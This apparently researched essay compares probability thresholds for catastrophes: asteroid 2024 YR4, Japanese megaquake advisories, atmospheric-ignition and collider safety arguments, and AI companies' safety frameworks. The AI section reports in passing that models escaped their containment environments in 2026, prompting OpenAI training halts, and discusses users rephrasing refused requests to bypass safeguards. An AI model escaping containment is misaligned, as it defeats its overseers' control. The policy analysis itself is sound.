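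On 18 February the estimates peaked at 3.1% (NASA), 2.8% (ESA) and 2.3% (the Italian centre). Moonlight had prevented new observations for about a week, and the asteroid was by then so faint that only larger telescopes could follow it. In *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026), Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues credit the observations from the second half of February with ending the alarm. ESA's estimate halved in a day and was down to 0.16% by 21 February. On 24 February IAWN put the probability at 0.004% and gave the all-clear in its *Final Notification* (2025).

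Some of the remaining possible orbits led to the Moon. By June 2025 the chance of a lunar impact was 4.3%, higher than the estimate for the Earth had ever been. This triggered no formal warning because the criteria cover only the Earth, although Micheli and colleagues thought a lunar impact could also affect people on Earth. Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 for another look, but the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026. On 5 March NASA (2026) announced that it would miss the Moon's surface by 21,200 kilometres. The uncertainty in that distance is about 800 kilometres, according to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026), so the distance is about 26 times its standard error.

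### Why the estimate rose before it collapsed

Astronomers knew the plane of the asteroid's orbit well, but not exactly how far along the orbit it would be in December 2032. Its possible positions therefore formed a long, thin strip, and the strip ran across the Earth. Suppose that the positions along the strip follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the centre of the curve is a distance d from the Earth. If the Earth's width W (12,756 kilometres) is small compared with σ, the probability of impact is

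P ≈ W/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−d²/2σ²)

Each new observation shrinks σ. The table shows the effect for an asteroid that will miss by 100,000 kilometres and for one heading straight at the Earth. The distances are invented, and the calculation leaves out the shifts in d that new observations also cause.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Estimate if the centre is 100,000 km away | Estimate if the centre is on the Earth |
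|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 500,000 km | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 200,000 km | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 100,000 km | 3.1% | 5% |
| 50,000 km | 1.4% | 10% |
| 25,000 km | under 0.01% | 20% |

At first the two columns are almost identical. The strip shortens while the Earth stays the same size, so the Earth "fills up a larger fraction" of it (ESA, 2025). The first part of the formula, W/(σ√(2π)), describes this growth. The probability peaks when σ equals d. Once σ is smaller than d, the exponential falls faster than the first part grows. The Earth is then in the tail of the curve, and a little more precision removes almost all of the risk. The dilution of collision probabilities in orbit has the same cause.

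A rising estimate is therefore what astronomers should expect to see for a while whether the asteroid is going to hit or narrowly miss.

### What a calibrated 1% implies

The asteroid's estimated chance of impact rose from 1.4% to 2.2% to 3.1%. In *Low-flying rocks*, the statistician Thomas Lumley (2025) wrote that it would most likely keep rising for a while and then suddenly drop to zero. If the estimates are calibrated, the average of the values that the estimate might take next week equals its value today. Likely small rises must therefore balance the possible large drop to zero.

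The same property limits how often an estimate can climb. Suppose that the estimate is now 1%, and that q is the chance that it ever reaches 3.1%. Of the asteroids that get that far, at least 3.1% will hit. Those impacts are only some of all the impacts, which make up 1% of the cases, so

q × 3.1% ≤ 1%

and q is at most about 32%, or one in three. By the same reasoning, an asteroid that starts at 0.05%, as 2024 YR4 did, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 1%. One that has reached 3.1% has at most a 31% chance of reaching the 10% at which planning on the ground would begin.

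This limit also provides a quick way to check other people's figures. Borzych reports that in mid-January a NASA simulation gave a 70% chance that the estimate would pass 1%. That would require an estimate of at least 0.7% at the time, but NASA's was still about 0.5% on 21 January. Either the simulation was not calibrated or the review describes it imprecisely.

Of 100 asteroids that reach an impact probability of exactly 1%, about 99 will miss. Farnocchia used this to estimate how often such alarms should happen. An asteroid of this size hits the Earth about once in 5,000 years, so if one alarm in 100 precedes an impact, there should be an alarm about every 50 years. IAWN can expect to issue warnings more often, because its criteria include asteroids as small as 10 metres, and smaller asteroids hit more often. New telescopes should also find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as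 present ones do.

A single miss is almost no evidence for or against the 1.3% estimate, because the asteroid would usually miss whether that estimate was correct or was a careless one that should have been 0.1%. Astronomers can trust the estimate because it comes from well-tested physics and from measurement errors that they can check against other objects.

### Japan's week-long earthquake advisories

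When a large earthquake strikes near a fault zone that could produce a much larger one, the Japan Meteorological Agency examines the earthquake's size and position and may issue an advisory. Scientists put the chance of a "megaquake", of magnitude 8 or more, at about 1% after an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more, according to AFP's *Japan lifts megaquake advisory week after powerful tremor* (2025). This estimate is based on how often large earthquakes have followed smaller ones, a record that provides little information about any particular fault.

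On 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in the south, the agency issued its first such advisory for the Nankai Trough, an 800-kilometre undersea zone off the Pacific coast. The authorities said that the risk was higher than usual but still low, and that a megaquake was not necessarily imminent. China Daily (2024) reported that an earthquake and tsunami there could kill 323,000 people in the worst case.

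No megaquake followed the warning, but people cancelled thousands of hotel bookings in the areas at risk, in what would have been one of the busiest seasons of the year. They also bought so many disaster kits and daily necessities that officials had to ask them not to hoard, according to The Korea Times (2024).

The second case followed a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori, in the north, which injured more than 40 people on 8 December 2025. Early the next morning, the agency issued its northern advisory for the first time since introducing it in 2022. Officials said that the advisory was not a prediction and that the probability of a megaquake was only about 1% (Nagy, 2025, *Japan issues advisory for a possible megaquake following 7.5-magnitude temblor*). They asked residents of a wide area to stay ready to evacuate at any time (Jiji Press, 2025, *Many in Japan Urged to Stay Ready to Evacuate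 after Aomori Quake*), but did not tell them to leave.

Another earthquake struck nearby on 12 December. The agency did not extend the advisory, because this was not the magnitude 8 event it had warned of (Adnkronos' *Tsunami Advisories Issued Briefly for Northern Japan*, 2025). The advisory expired at the end of 15 December, but the government asked people to remain prepared. A fixed end date lets hotels reopen their bookings and spares officials from having to prove that it is safe to end the advisory, although some danger remains after the seventh day.

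On 20 April 2026 a magnitude 7.7 earthquake off Sanriku, a little further south, led to a second northern advisory. The advisory covered 182 municipalities from Hokkaido to Chiba and again lasted a week, according to *Earthquake Advisory* (2026).

### Whether the advisories are worth their cost

Hotels lost money because of the August 2024 advisory, but nobody seems to have published a total for its cost. Suppose it cost $100 million and better preparation would have prevented 1% of the deaths in the worst case, or about 3,200. At the $6.5 million per life that Stern and Wiener used for terrorism, preventing those deaths would be worth $21 billion. The advisory would then break even if the probability of a megaquake were 0.1/21, or about 0.5%. A more typical megaquake would kill fewer people than the worst case, which raises the break-even probability, while counting injuries and property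 damage would lower it.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption about how much the advisory helped. Ohtani and Hayashi surveyed people online afterwards and found that far more of them knew about this type of advisory than a year earlier, but that the advisory had little effect on their preparedness. A quarter took no action. If the advisory would have prevented only one death in 1,000, the break-even probability rises to about 5%, well above any probability the authorities claimed. On this evidence, the strongest criticism of the 2024 advisory is that it did more to keep people away from hotels than to get households to prepare.

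The costs and benefits also fell on different people. A family that cancelled a beach holiday lost little and avoided some risk, while the hotel owner lost a week's income in high season.

### Do false alarms wear out trust?

Roulston and Smith's cost-loss model, in which people heed warnings less after false alarms, suggests that too low a threshold could undermine a warning system. The Japanese evidence on this is thin because Ohtani and Hayashi's survey followed the first advisory of its kind and can't show how people respond after several. It does suggest that many people do little even before they have had a false alarm, so inaction after later false alarms would not by itself prove that they had lost trust.

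Experience is also a poor guide to whether such warnings are accurate. If each advisory correctly carries a 1% risk, the chance that ten advisories pass without a megaquake is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The chance that 100 pass without one is still about 37%. Someone who judges the system by outcomes will probably conclude that it is always wrong.

If officials say that the chance of an event has risen to 1% and nothing happens, they may well have been right, but people will give them credit only if they remember the number and not a prediction that the event would happen. ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact also meant a 99% chance of a miss, and NASA asked other organisations not to publish maps of where the asteroid might land. One newspaper redrew an amateur's map so that the path ran over several countries that had not been on it. Borzych nevertheless judged the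 publicity a success because most articles were accurate. However, NASA had ordered this review of its own work, and accurate coverage does not show that people would heed the next warning.

### Why 1% is workable here

Astronomers first responded to 2024 YR4 by making more observations, starting when the impact probability was far below 1%. By mid-January, some were discussing time on the Webb telescope. The formal warning added coordination among observatories and a notice to governments. These measures cost little compared with the damage an impact could do to a city, so the break-even probability was low. More observations were also the best way to find out whether any further action was necessary. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, an inspection required shutting down the reactor.

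The asteroid criteria call for more action as the probability rises or less time remains, and under the Japanese advisories, people are asked to prepare before they are asked to leave. Unlike Cheney's rule, neither system treats a 1% chance as a certainty, so a mistaken estimate has limited consequences. If the true risk was 0.1%, astronomers wasted some telescope time or some people packed a bag unnecessarily. If it was 10%, further observations would probably show this for an asteroid, though not for an earthquake. The analysts also had less reason to want a low estimate than an aircraft manufacturer or a reactor owner, because they had no product to keep on the market.

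The decision about 2024 YR4 could have been much harder. In early February, IAWN's analysts thought there was a real possibility that a significant risk would remain when the asteroid faded from view. If the estimate had stayed at 3% and astronomers had needed to wait until 2028 for better data, a $1 billion mission that was sure to work would have been worthwhile only if an impact would cost more than about $33 billion on average. The possible impact sites stretched from the eastern Pacific across South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia, so the loss could have been almost nothing or a large part of a city. The 1% threshold would have prompted the space agencies to start planning, but they would have needed another basis for deciding whether to launch.

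## Atmospheric ignition, particle colliders and errors in the calculation itself

Astronomers settled the question of asteroid 2024 YR4 by observing it again. Physicists who asked whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, or whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, had to rely on calculation and indirect evidence, because the only direct test was to go ahead. Where they gave probabilities, these were often so low that a mistake in the reasoning was a bigger worry than the calculated risk.

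### The 1942 question

In 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss the design of an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked what such a bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, so a hot enough explosion might start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. The physicists also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024).

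J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, while Hans Bethe stayed behind and did the calculations. In a 1991 interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe recalled that he had found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". After Bethe's calculations, Emil Konopinski studied the reaction more thoroughly at Los Alamos.

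Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in an August 1946 report, a year after the first nuclear test. They compared the energy that fusion would release in a patch of hot air with the energy the air's electrons would radiate away. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the patch cools and the reaction dies out. Where they were unsure of the physics, they chose the most dangerous assumption, for example that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide. The losses still exceeded the energy released. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far bigger than any then planned could produce such temperatures.

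The report ended more cautiously. It left open a "distant" chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. The physicist Adrian Kent considers the report's case against ignition convincing, but points out that it gave no probability of catastrophe and no results from which anyone could calculate one (Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*).

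### Compton's three in a million

The probability comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, in which Compton says he would have stopped the project if calculations had shown that the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million. Buck added that the calculated figure was slightly lower, so the work continued. The story has since inspired calls for AI companies to calculate a similar number.

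About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed more people than that on an average day, so the limit is not obviously reckless if the bomb was likely to shorten the war and we count only the people alive at the time. But Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to "run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind", which suggests a limit of zero.

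Bethe denied that any such probability had existed. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 1991 he said that Compton had never seen the calculations. In 2000 he suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that the figure was far too large.

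Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he apparently never corrected Buck's article. This is compatible with most of what Bethe said. Compton may have had a limit in mind, but there is no known estimate he could have compared with it, so the limit probably didn't affect any decision. Horgan's article misreports the number as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

Bethe's statements had also become more certain. Soon after the war, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. But new work supported the later certainty. After Dudley's article, the director of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory reported that "extremely conservative calculations" had shown ignition to be completely impossible, even with unrealistically powerful bombs.

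### Using cosmic rays to limit the risk

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to collide gold nuclei in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned in *Scientific American* that the collisions might conceivably create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract nuclei and absorb them until it converted the whole planet. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that his comments set off a surge of media inquiries. Brookhaven asked him and three colleagues to review the danger.

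The reviewers' main argument was theoretical. A disaster would require strangelets to be stable, survive at small sizes, carry a negative charge and form in the collider, and the reviewers thought each of these unlikely. In one model, a suitable strangelet would form once per 10⁴⁶ collisions, while RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

They also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have been colliding at high energies for billions of years (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*). The method is simplest for another feared disaster, in which a collision makes empty space itself collapse into a different state. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened where we would have felt the effects, and none has caused this. The chance per collision is therefore unlikely to be much above 1 in 10⁴⁷, which limits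 the risk from RHIC to about

(2 × 10¹¹) ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

The reviewers based their limit for strangelets on the survival of the Moon. About 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have occurred on its surface. A strangelet formed there would be moving fast and would usually break up, so the reviewers assumed that only one in a million would survive. That leaves the equivalent of 10²² trials and gives a limit of 2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10²², or 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

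The answer depends heavily on which natural collisions count as similar enough to RHIC's. The last column of this table multiplies each limit by a world population of six billion.

| Collisions on the Moon | Upper limit on the risk from RHIC over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, lower energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
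| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, RHIC's energy | No useful limit | No useful limit |

The collisions most like the real experiment are too rare to limit the risk. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies. Kent notes that if dangerous strangelets formed at exactly the rate allowed by the limit in that row, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. A limit with 95% confidence would be three times higher.

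Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, worried that perhaps no strangelet formed on the Moon could survive. Their paper, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, instead considers cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. These collisions could produce slow strangelets, which would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet must be below about 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, which for RHIC means below about 2 in a billion per year.

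This argument also has a gap, which Jaffe and colleagues describe. A strangelet that lasted a fraction of a second would decay long before it reached a star, but might survive long enough to do damage at RHIC. They add that such a gap weakens the astronomical evidence without making strangelets any more likely, and that no limit is possible "if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions".

### Kent's question about the acceptable level

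Dar and colleagues divided one by their upper limit on the annual risk and concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But if the risk were at that limit, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. The first version of the Brookhaven review contained a similar error, describing a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the reviewers removed the phrase and said that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original version, and knew of no effort to seek approval again.

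Kent's broader complaint was that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may proceed. The CERN limit of 2 in 100 million over ten years allows 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

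Kent then tried to derive a limit from existing policy. British guidance on nuclear waste set a limit of one in a million per year on the risk of an event that would kill about five people. A catastrophe that killed six billion would be about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be a billion times lower, or 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years lowers the limit to about 10⁻²². Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a much looser standard, under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly 10⁻⁹ per year. The strictest and loosest of these limits differ by a factor of ten trillion.

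Kent accepts in part the obvious objection that his limits leave out the benefits of the research. The break-even rule shows how much this omission could matter. At the $6.5 million per life that Stern and Wiener used for terrorism, 120 expected deaths amount to $780 million, which a major scientific project might conceivably be worth. The 60,000 expected deaths in the table amount to $390 billion, which is much harder to justify. But all these figures are upper limits. Kent says that the true risk is zero if current theory is correct, and he did not assess whether the theoretical arguments were enough on their own.

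### What happens if the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identified a problem that affects every one of these limits. A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe assuming that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so the full probability is the sum of two parts:

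**P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)**

Here P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second part, so making the report's number smaller hardly lowers it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the laboratory's next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), would cause a black-hole disaster. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the formula lowers the total only from 1.001 to 1.000 in a million.

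A single argument therefore cannot show that a risk is below a very low threshold, however low its estimate, unless there are separate reasons to think that a flaw in the argument would be very unlikely or harmless. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk if it is flawed would have to be below one in a trillion to meet Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵. For a threshold of 1%, an extra risk of one in a million makes no difference. Larger flaws can still matter at higher thresholds, as the omitted corrosion did at Davis-Besse.

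A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That estimate comes from biomedical research, and physics may be more reliable. But the CERN argument about supernovae has around 30 steps, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

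In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the cosmic-ray reasoning. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even in a universe where planets were often destroyed, everyone alive to check would be on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

### The Castle Bravo test

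An error in a related calculation had worse results. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. They understood the theory, but their model omitted the contribution of lithium-7, a material in the bomb that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

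Castle Bravo does not show that the ignition calculation was equally unreliable, because the bomb's designers wanted an accurate forecast, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately exaggerated the danger, which left room for error. But the Castle Bravo model was missing a reaction, and exaggerating the known reactions cannot correct that kind of mistake. The ignition report itself left open the possibility of a "less simple" way for the air to burn. The test also shows that expert physicists at the same laboratory could make such a mistake when they knew the stakes were high.

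### Adding independent arguments

Ord and colleagues accept the reply that a second argument can protect against a flaw in the first. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The table shows the total risk, assuming that the risk is one in a billion whenever at least one argument is sound.

| Risk if every argument is flawed | Total risk with one argument | Total risk with two independent arguments |
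|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million | 1 in a billion |

In CERN's 2008 safety study of the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used three arguments, each covering the case in which the previous one failed. By then some theorists thought that the collider might produce tiny black holes. Giddings and Mangano first argued that these would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made similar black holes that the Earth would have stopped long ago, so the Earth's survival would show that they were harmless. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars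 that astronomers can still see.

Fully independent arguments are hard to achieve. Kent warned that the theoretical and astronomical arguments about RHIC share assumptions, so one mistake could undermine both. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared mistake, the chance that both arguments fail would be about 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in a million. Adding more arguments with the same weakness would not reduce that chance.

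The other reply is that the risk in the flawed case is a guess. The table's first column ranges from 1 in 10 to one in a million, which changes the total for a single argument by a factor of about 50,000. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" of the right value. A defender of the colliders could reasonably choose a very low value, since most errors in a proof of safety would not make the Earth easier to destroy. Ord and colleagues answer that a low value needs an argument too. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk in the flawed case would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a figure.

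They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion would rise to about one in 10 million. This result is only as reliable as the one-in-a-million figure used to calculate it. The formula is therefore better for showing that a very low estimate is unproven than for producing a new estimate that a regulator could compare with a threshold.

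The LHC has run for years without harm, but this can't distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from no risk. For future experiments, Ord and colleagues recommended that one team assess the risk while another tries to demonstrate a danger, with each criticising the other's work. Kent had made a similar proposal in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. He also wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk well before anyone had an experiment to defend, and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment.

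## What AI developers and governments use to decide when to stop

Kent wanted physicists to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone had an experiment to defend. AI companies have been setting limits in advance since 2023, but hardly any are probabilities. Most describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026, both times because a model had escaped the environment meant to contain it, not because a risk estimate had crossed a threshold.

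### Thresholds for risk, capability and compute

A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm from an AI system. For example, the limit might be that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or halt. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which extra rules apply.

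Koessler and colleagues compare compute, capability and risk thresholds by how closely they track harm and how easy they are to measure. A company can predict a model's training compute before training starts, but compute is only loosely related to danger. Capabilities are a better guide and companies can test for them, although the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Risk is what people care about, but it is the hardest to estimate.

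They would therefore use compute only to pick out models that need a closer look. The EU's AI Act does this by placing extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order set its threshold ten times higher and mainly required companies to notify the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Setting a capability threshold from a risk threshold

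Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. They said risk estimates could also inform these decisions directly but should not settle them alone. They would give risk thresholds a larger role if the estimates became more reliable.

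The connection between the two is a risk model, which maps the steps from an ability to a harm. Suppose that a company will accept an added risk of 1 in 10,000 per year of a mass-casualty biological attack. It estimates that ten groups a year would attempt one, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. A model that raises each group's chance to 1.1 in 10,000 adds

10 × (1.1 − 1)/10,000 = 1 in 10,000

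which is exactly the limit. The company should therefore require safeguards for any model that improves an attacker's chances by more than a tenth. If a later model raises each group's chance to 1 in 1,000, it adds 90 in 10,000, and the safeguards have to stop about 99% of the groups.

Once the company has set this threshold, its engineers can test how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory without re-estimating each time how many terrorist groups would attempt an attack. But if the company assumed ten groups and the real number is 100, the threshold allows ten times the intended risk, and no test of the model would reveal the error.

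Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold has two benefits besides those of committing in advance. It focuses a company's attention on harm to other people, and it lets the company choose how to reduce the risk, so regulators don't lock in safeguards that soon become outdated.

A major argument against fixed probability thresholds for AI is that nobody can yet estimate the risks well. There have been few accidents to learn from, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. Because a general-purpose technology has countless effects, somebody also has to decide which ones count. One proposal is to concentrate on single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream business could be held accountable.

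Choosing an acceptable level of risk involves value judgments, such as how much weight to give future generations. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model. That is a good reason to start discussing the level early, but a weaker reason to adopt a particular number before anyone can measure whether the risk exceeds it.

Two reviews suggest that the estimates had not improved enough by 2026 to change this advice. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best available methods. Methods developed for nuclear power assume that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for a model that people can use for almost anything. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that some harms,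 such as loss of human control over an AI system, have no relevant historical record.

### What companies and governments have committed to

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could define its thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors, and nearly all chose capabilities.

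The table summarises the main commitments. The rows for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI describe the versions of their policies that outside researchers audited in 2025.

| Commitment | What defines the line | Probability of harm? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Each company's choice | Optional | Mitigate, or do not develop or deploy |
| Anthropic | Capabilities | No | Stronger safeguards, or a pause in training more capable models |
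| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" capabilities | No | Safeguards before release (High) or during development too (Critical) |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" | No | Recommended security levels and a safety case |
| xAI | Size of the harm and test scores | No | Possible temporary shutdown |
| EU code of practice | Each company's acceptance criteria, with a safety margin | Optional | More safeguards, a halt or a recall |
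| California's SB 53 | Each company's published policy | No | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Each company's published policy | No | Fines |
| White House accord | Standards due by 31 January 2027 | None announced | Voluntary |

The EU's code comes closest to requiring a probability. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, companies that follow it must decide in advance what risk they will accept and leave a safety margin. The margin should allow for a model that improves after its assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and users who bypass its safeguards. Developers have often left out this margin. A company can also comply without stating a probability, because it may express its estimate either as a range of percentages and euros or as "moderate".

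California's law applies to the largest developers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no numerical limit on the probability. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It is harder to catch a company breaking its own policy if the policy is vague.

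OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both California's law and the EU code. It covers the models OpenAI has released, but only some of the risks from models it uses internally. That gap is significant because a company's own staff often use its most capable models first.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow in January. These deadlines cover how companies manage risk and set no limit on how much risk they may take.

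### An audit of twelve company policies

The research organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). No company stated how much risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity, or described a process for deciding this.

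Some developers specify how severe a harm they have in mind. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For attacks with weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism on critical infrastructure, xAI uses more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company specifies in its policy whether it would accept a 1% chance of such an event or only a one-in-a-million chance. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

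A capability threshold can be precise without a probability. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is reached when a full generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Researchers could disagree about what counts as a generation, but they could measure how long it took. Most companies' thresholds were vaguer and used undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift".

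Commitments to stop were also weak. Four companies shared the highest score for a clear policy of halting development, which was 50%. Anthropic and OpenAI both allowed themselves to take rivals' models into account, and Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model without them. The reasoning is that one more dangerous model would then add little risk.

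If a rule allows each new model to be up to 10% riskier than the most dangerous one already available, ten releases in a row can multiply the risk by about 2.6 without anyone breaking the rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares this to the frog in slowly heating water.

Stelling and colleagues scored written promises, so a company gets no credit for behaving better than its policy requires. They also took their standard from an earlier proposal by a group that included some of them, and a company could reasonably prefer a different approach to risk management. Unlike the overall percentages, the absence of a stated probability doesn't depend on that standard or on how they weighted the criteria.

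### Why 1 in 20 is not a risk of 5%

xAI's policy of August 2025 contains a number that looks like a probability threshold. The company would accept a model for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", which are test requests for dangerous help, such as with making a weapon. This measures how often the model's safeguards fail on a particular set of questions. To get from there to the probability of harm, one also needs to know how many people make such requests, how often they try again, and how much the answers help them.

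If a model refuses a question, the user can rephrase it. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, 20 attempts would get at least one answer 64% of the time, and 60 attempts would 95% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model might refuse one request however often someone repeats it, while a trick that works once may work for everyone who hears about it.

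Suppose people send a model 100,000 seriously dangerous requests a year and it answers 5% of them, or 5,000. If one answer in 10 million leads to a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 0.05%. If one in 10,000 does, the risk is about 39%, even though the model's test score is the same.

A limit on the answer rate is still useful for finding out whether a new version has weaker safeguards than the last one, and outsiders could check the rate using the same questions. Comparing it with aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour would be a mistake, because aviation's limit applies to a dangerous failure rather than to an answer rate.

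### The pauses of August and September 2026

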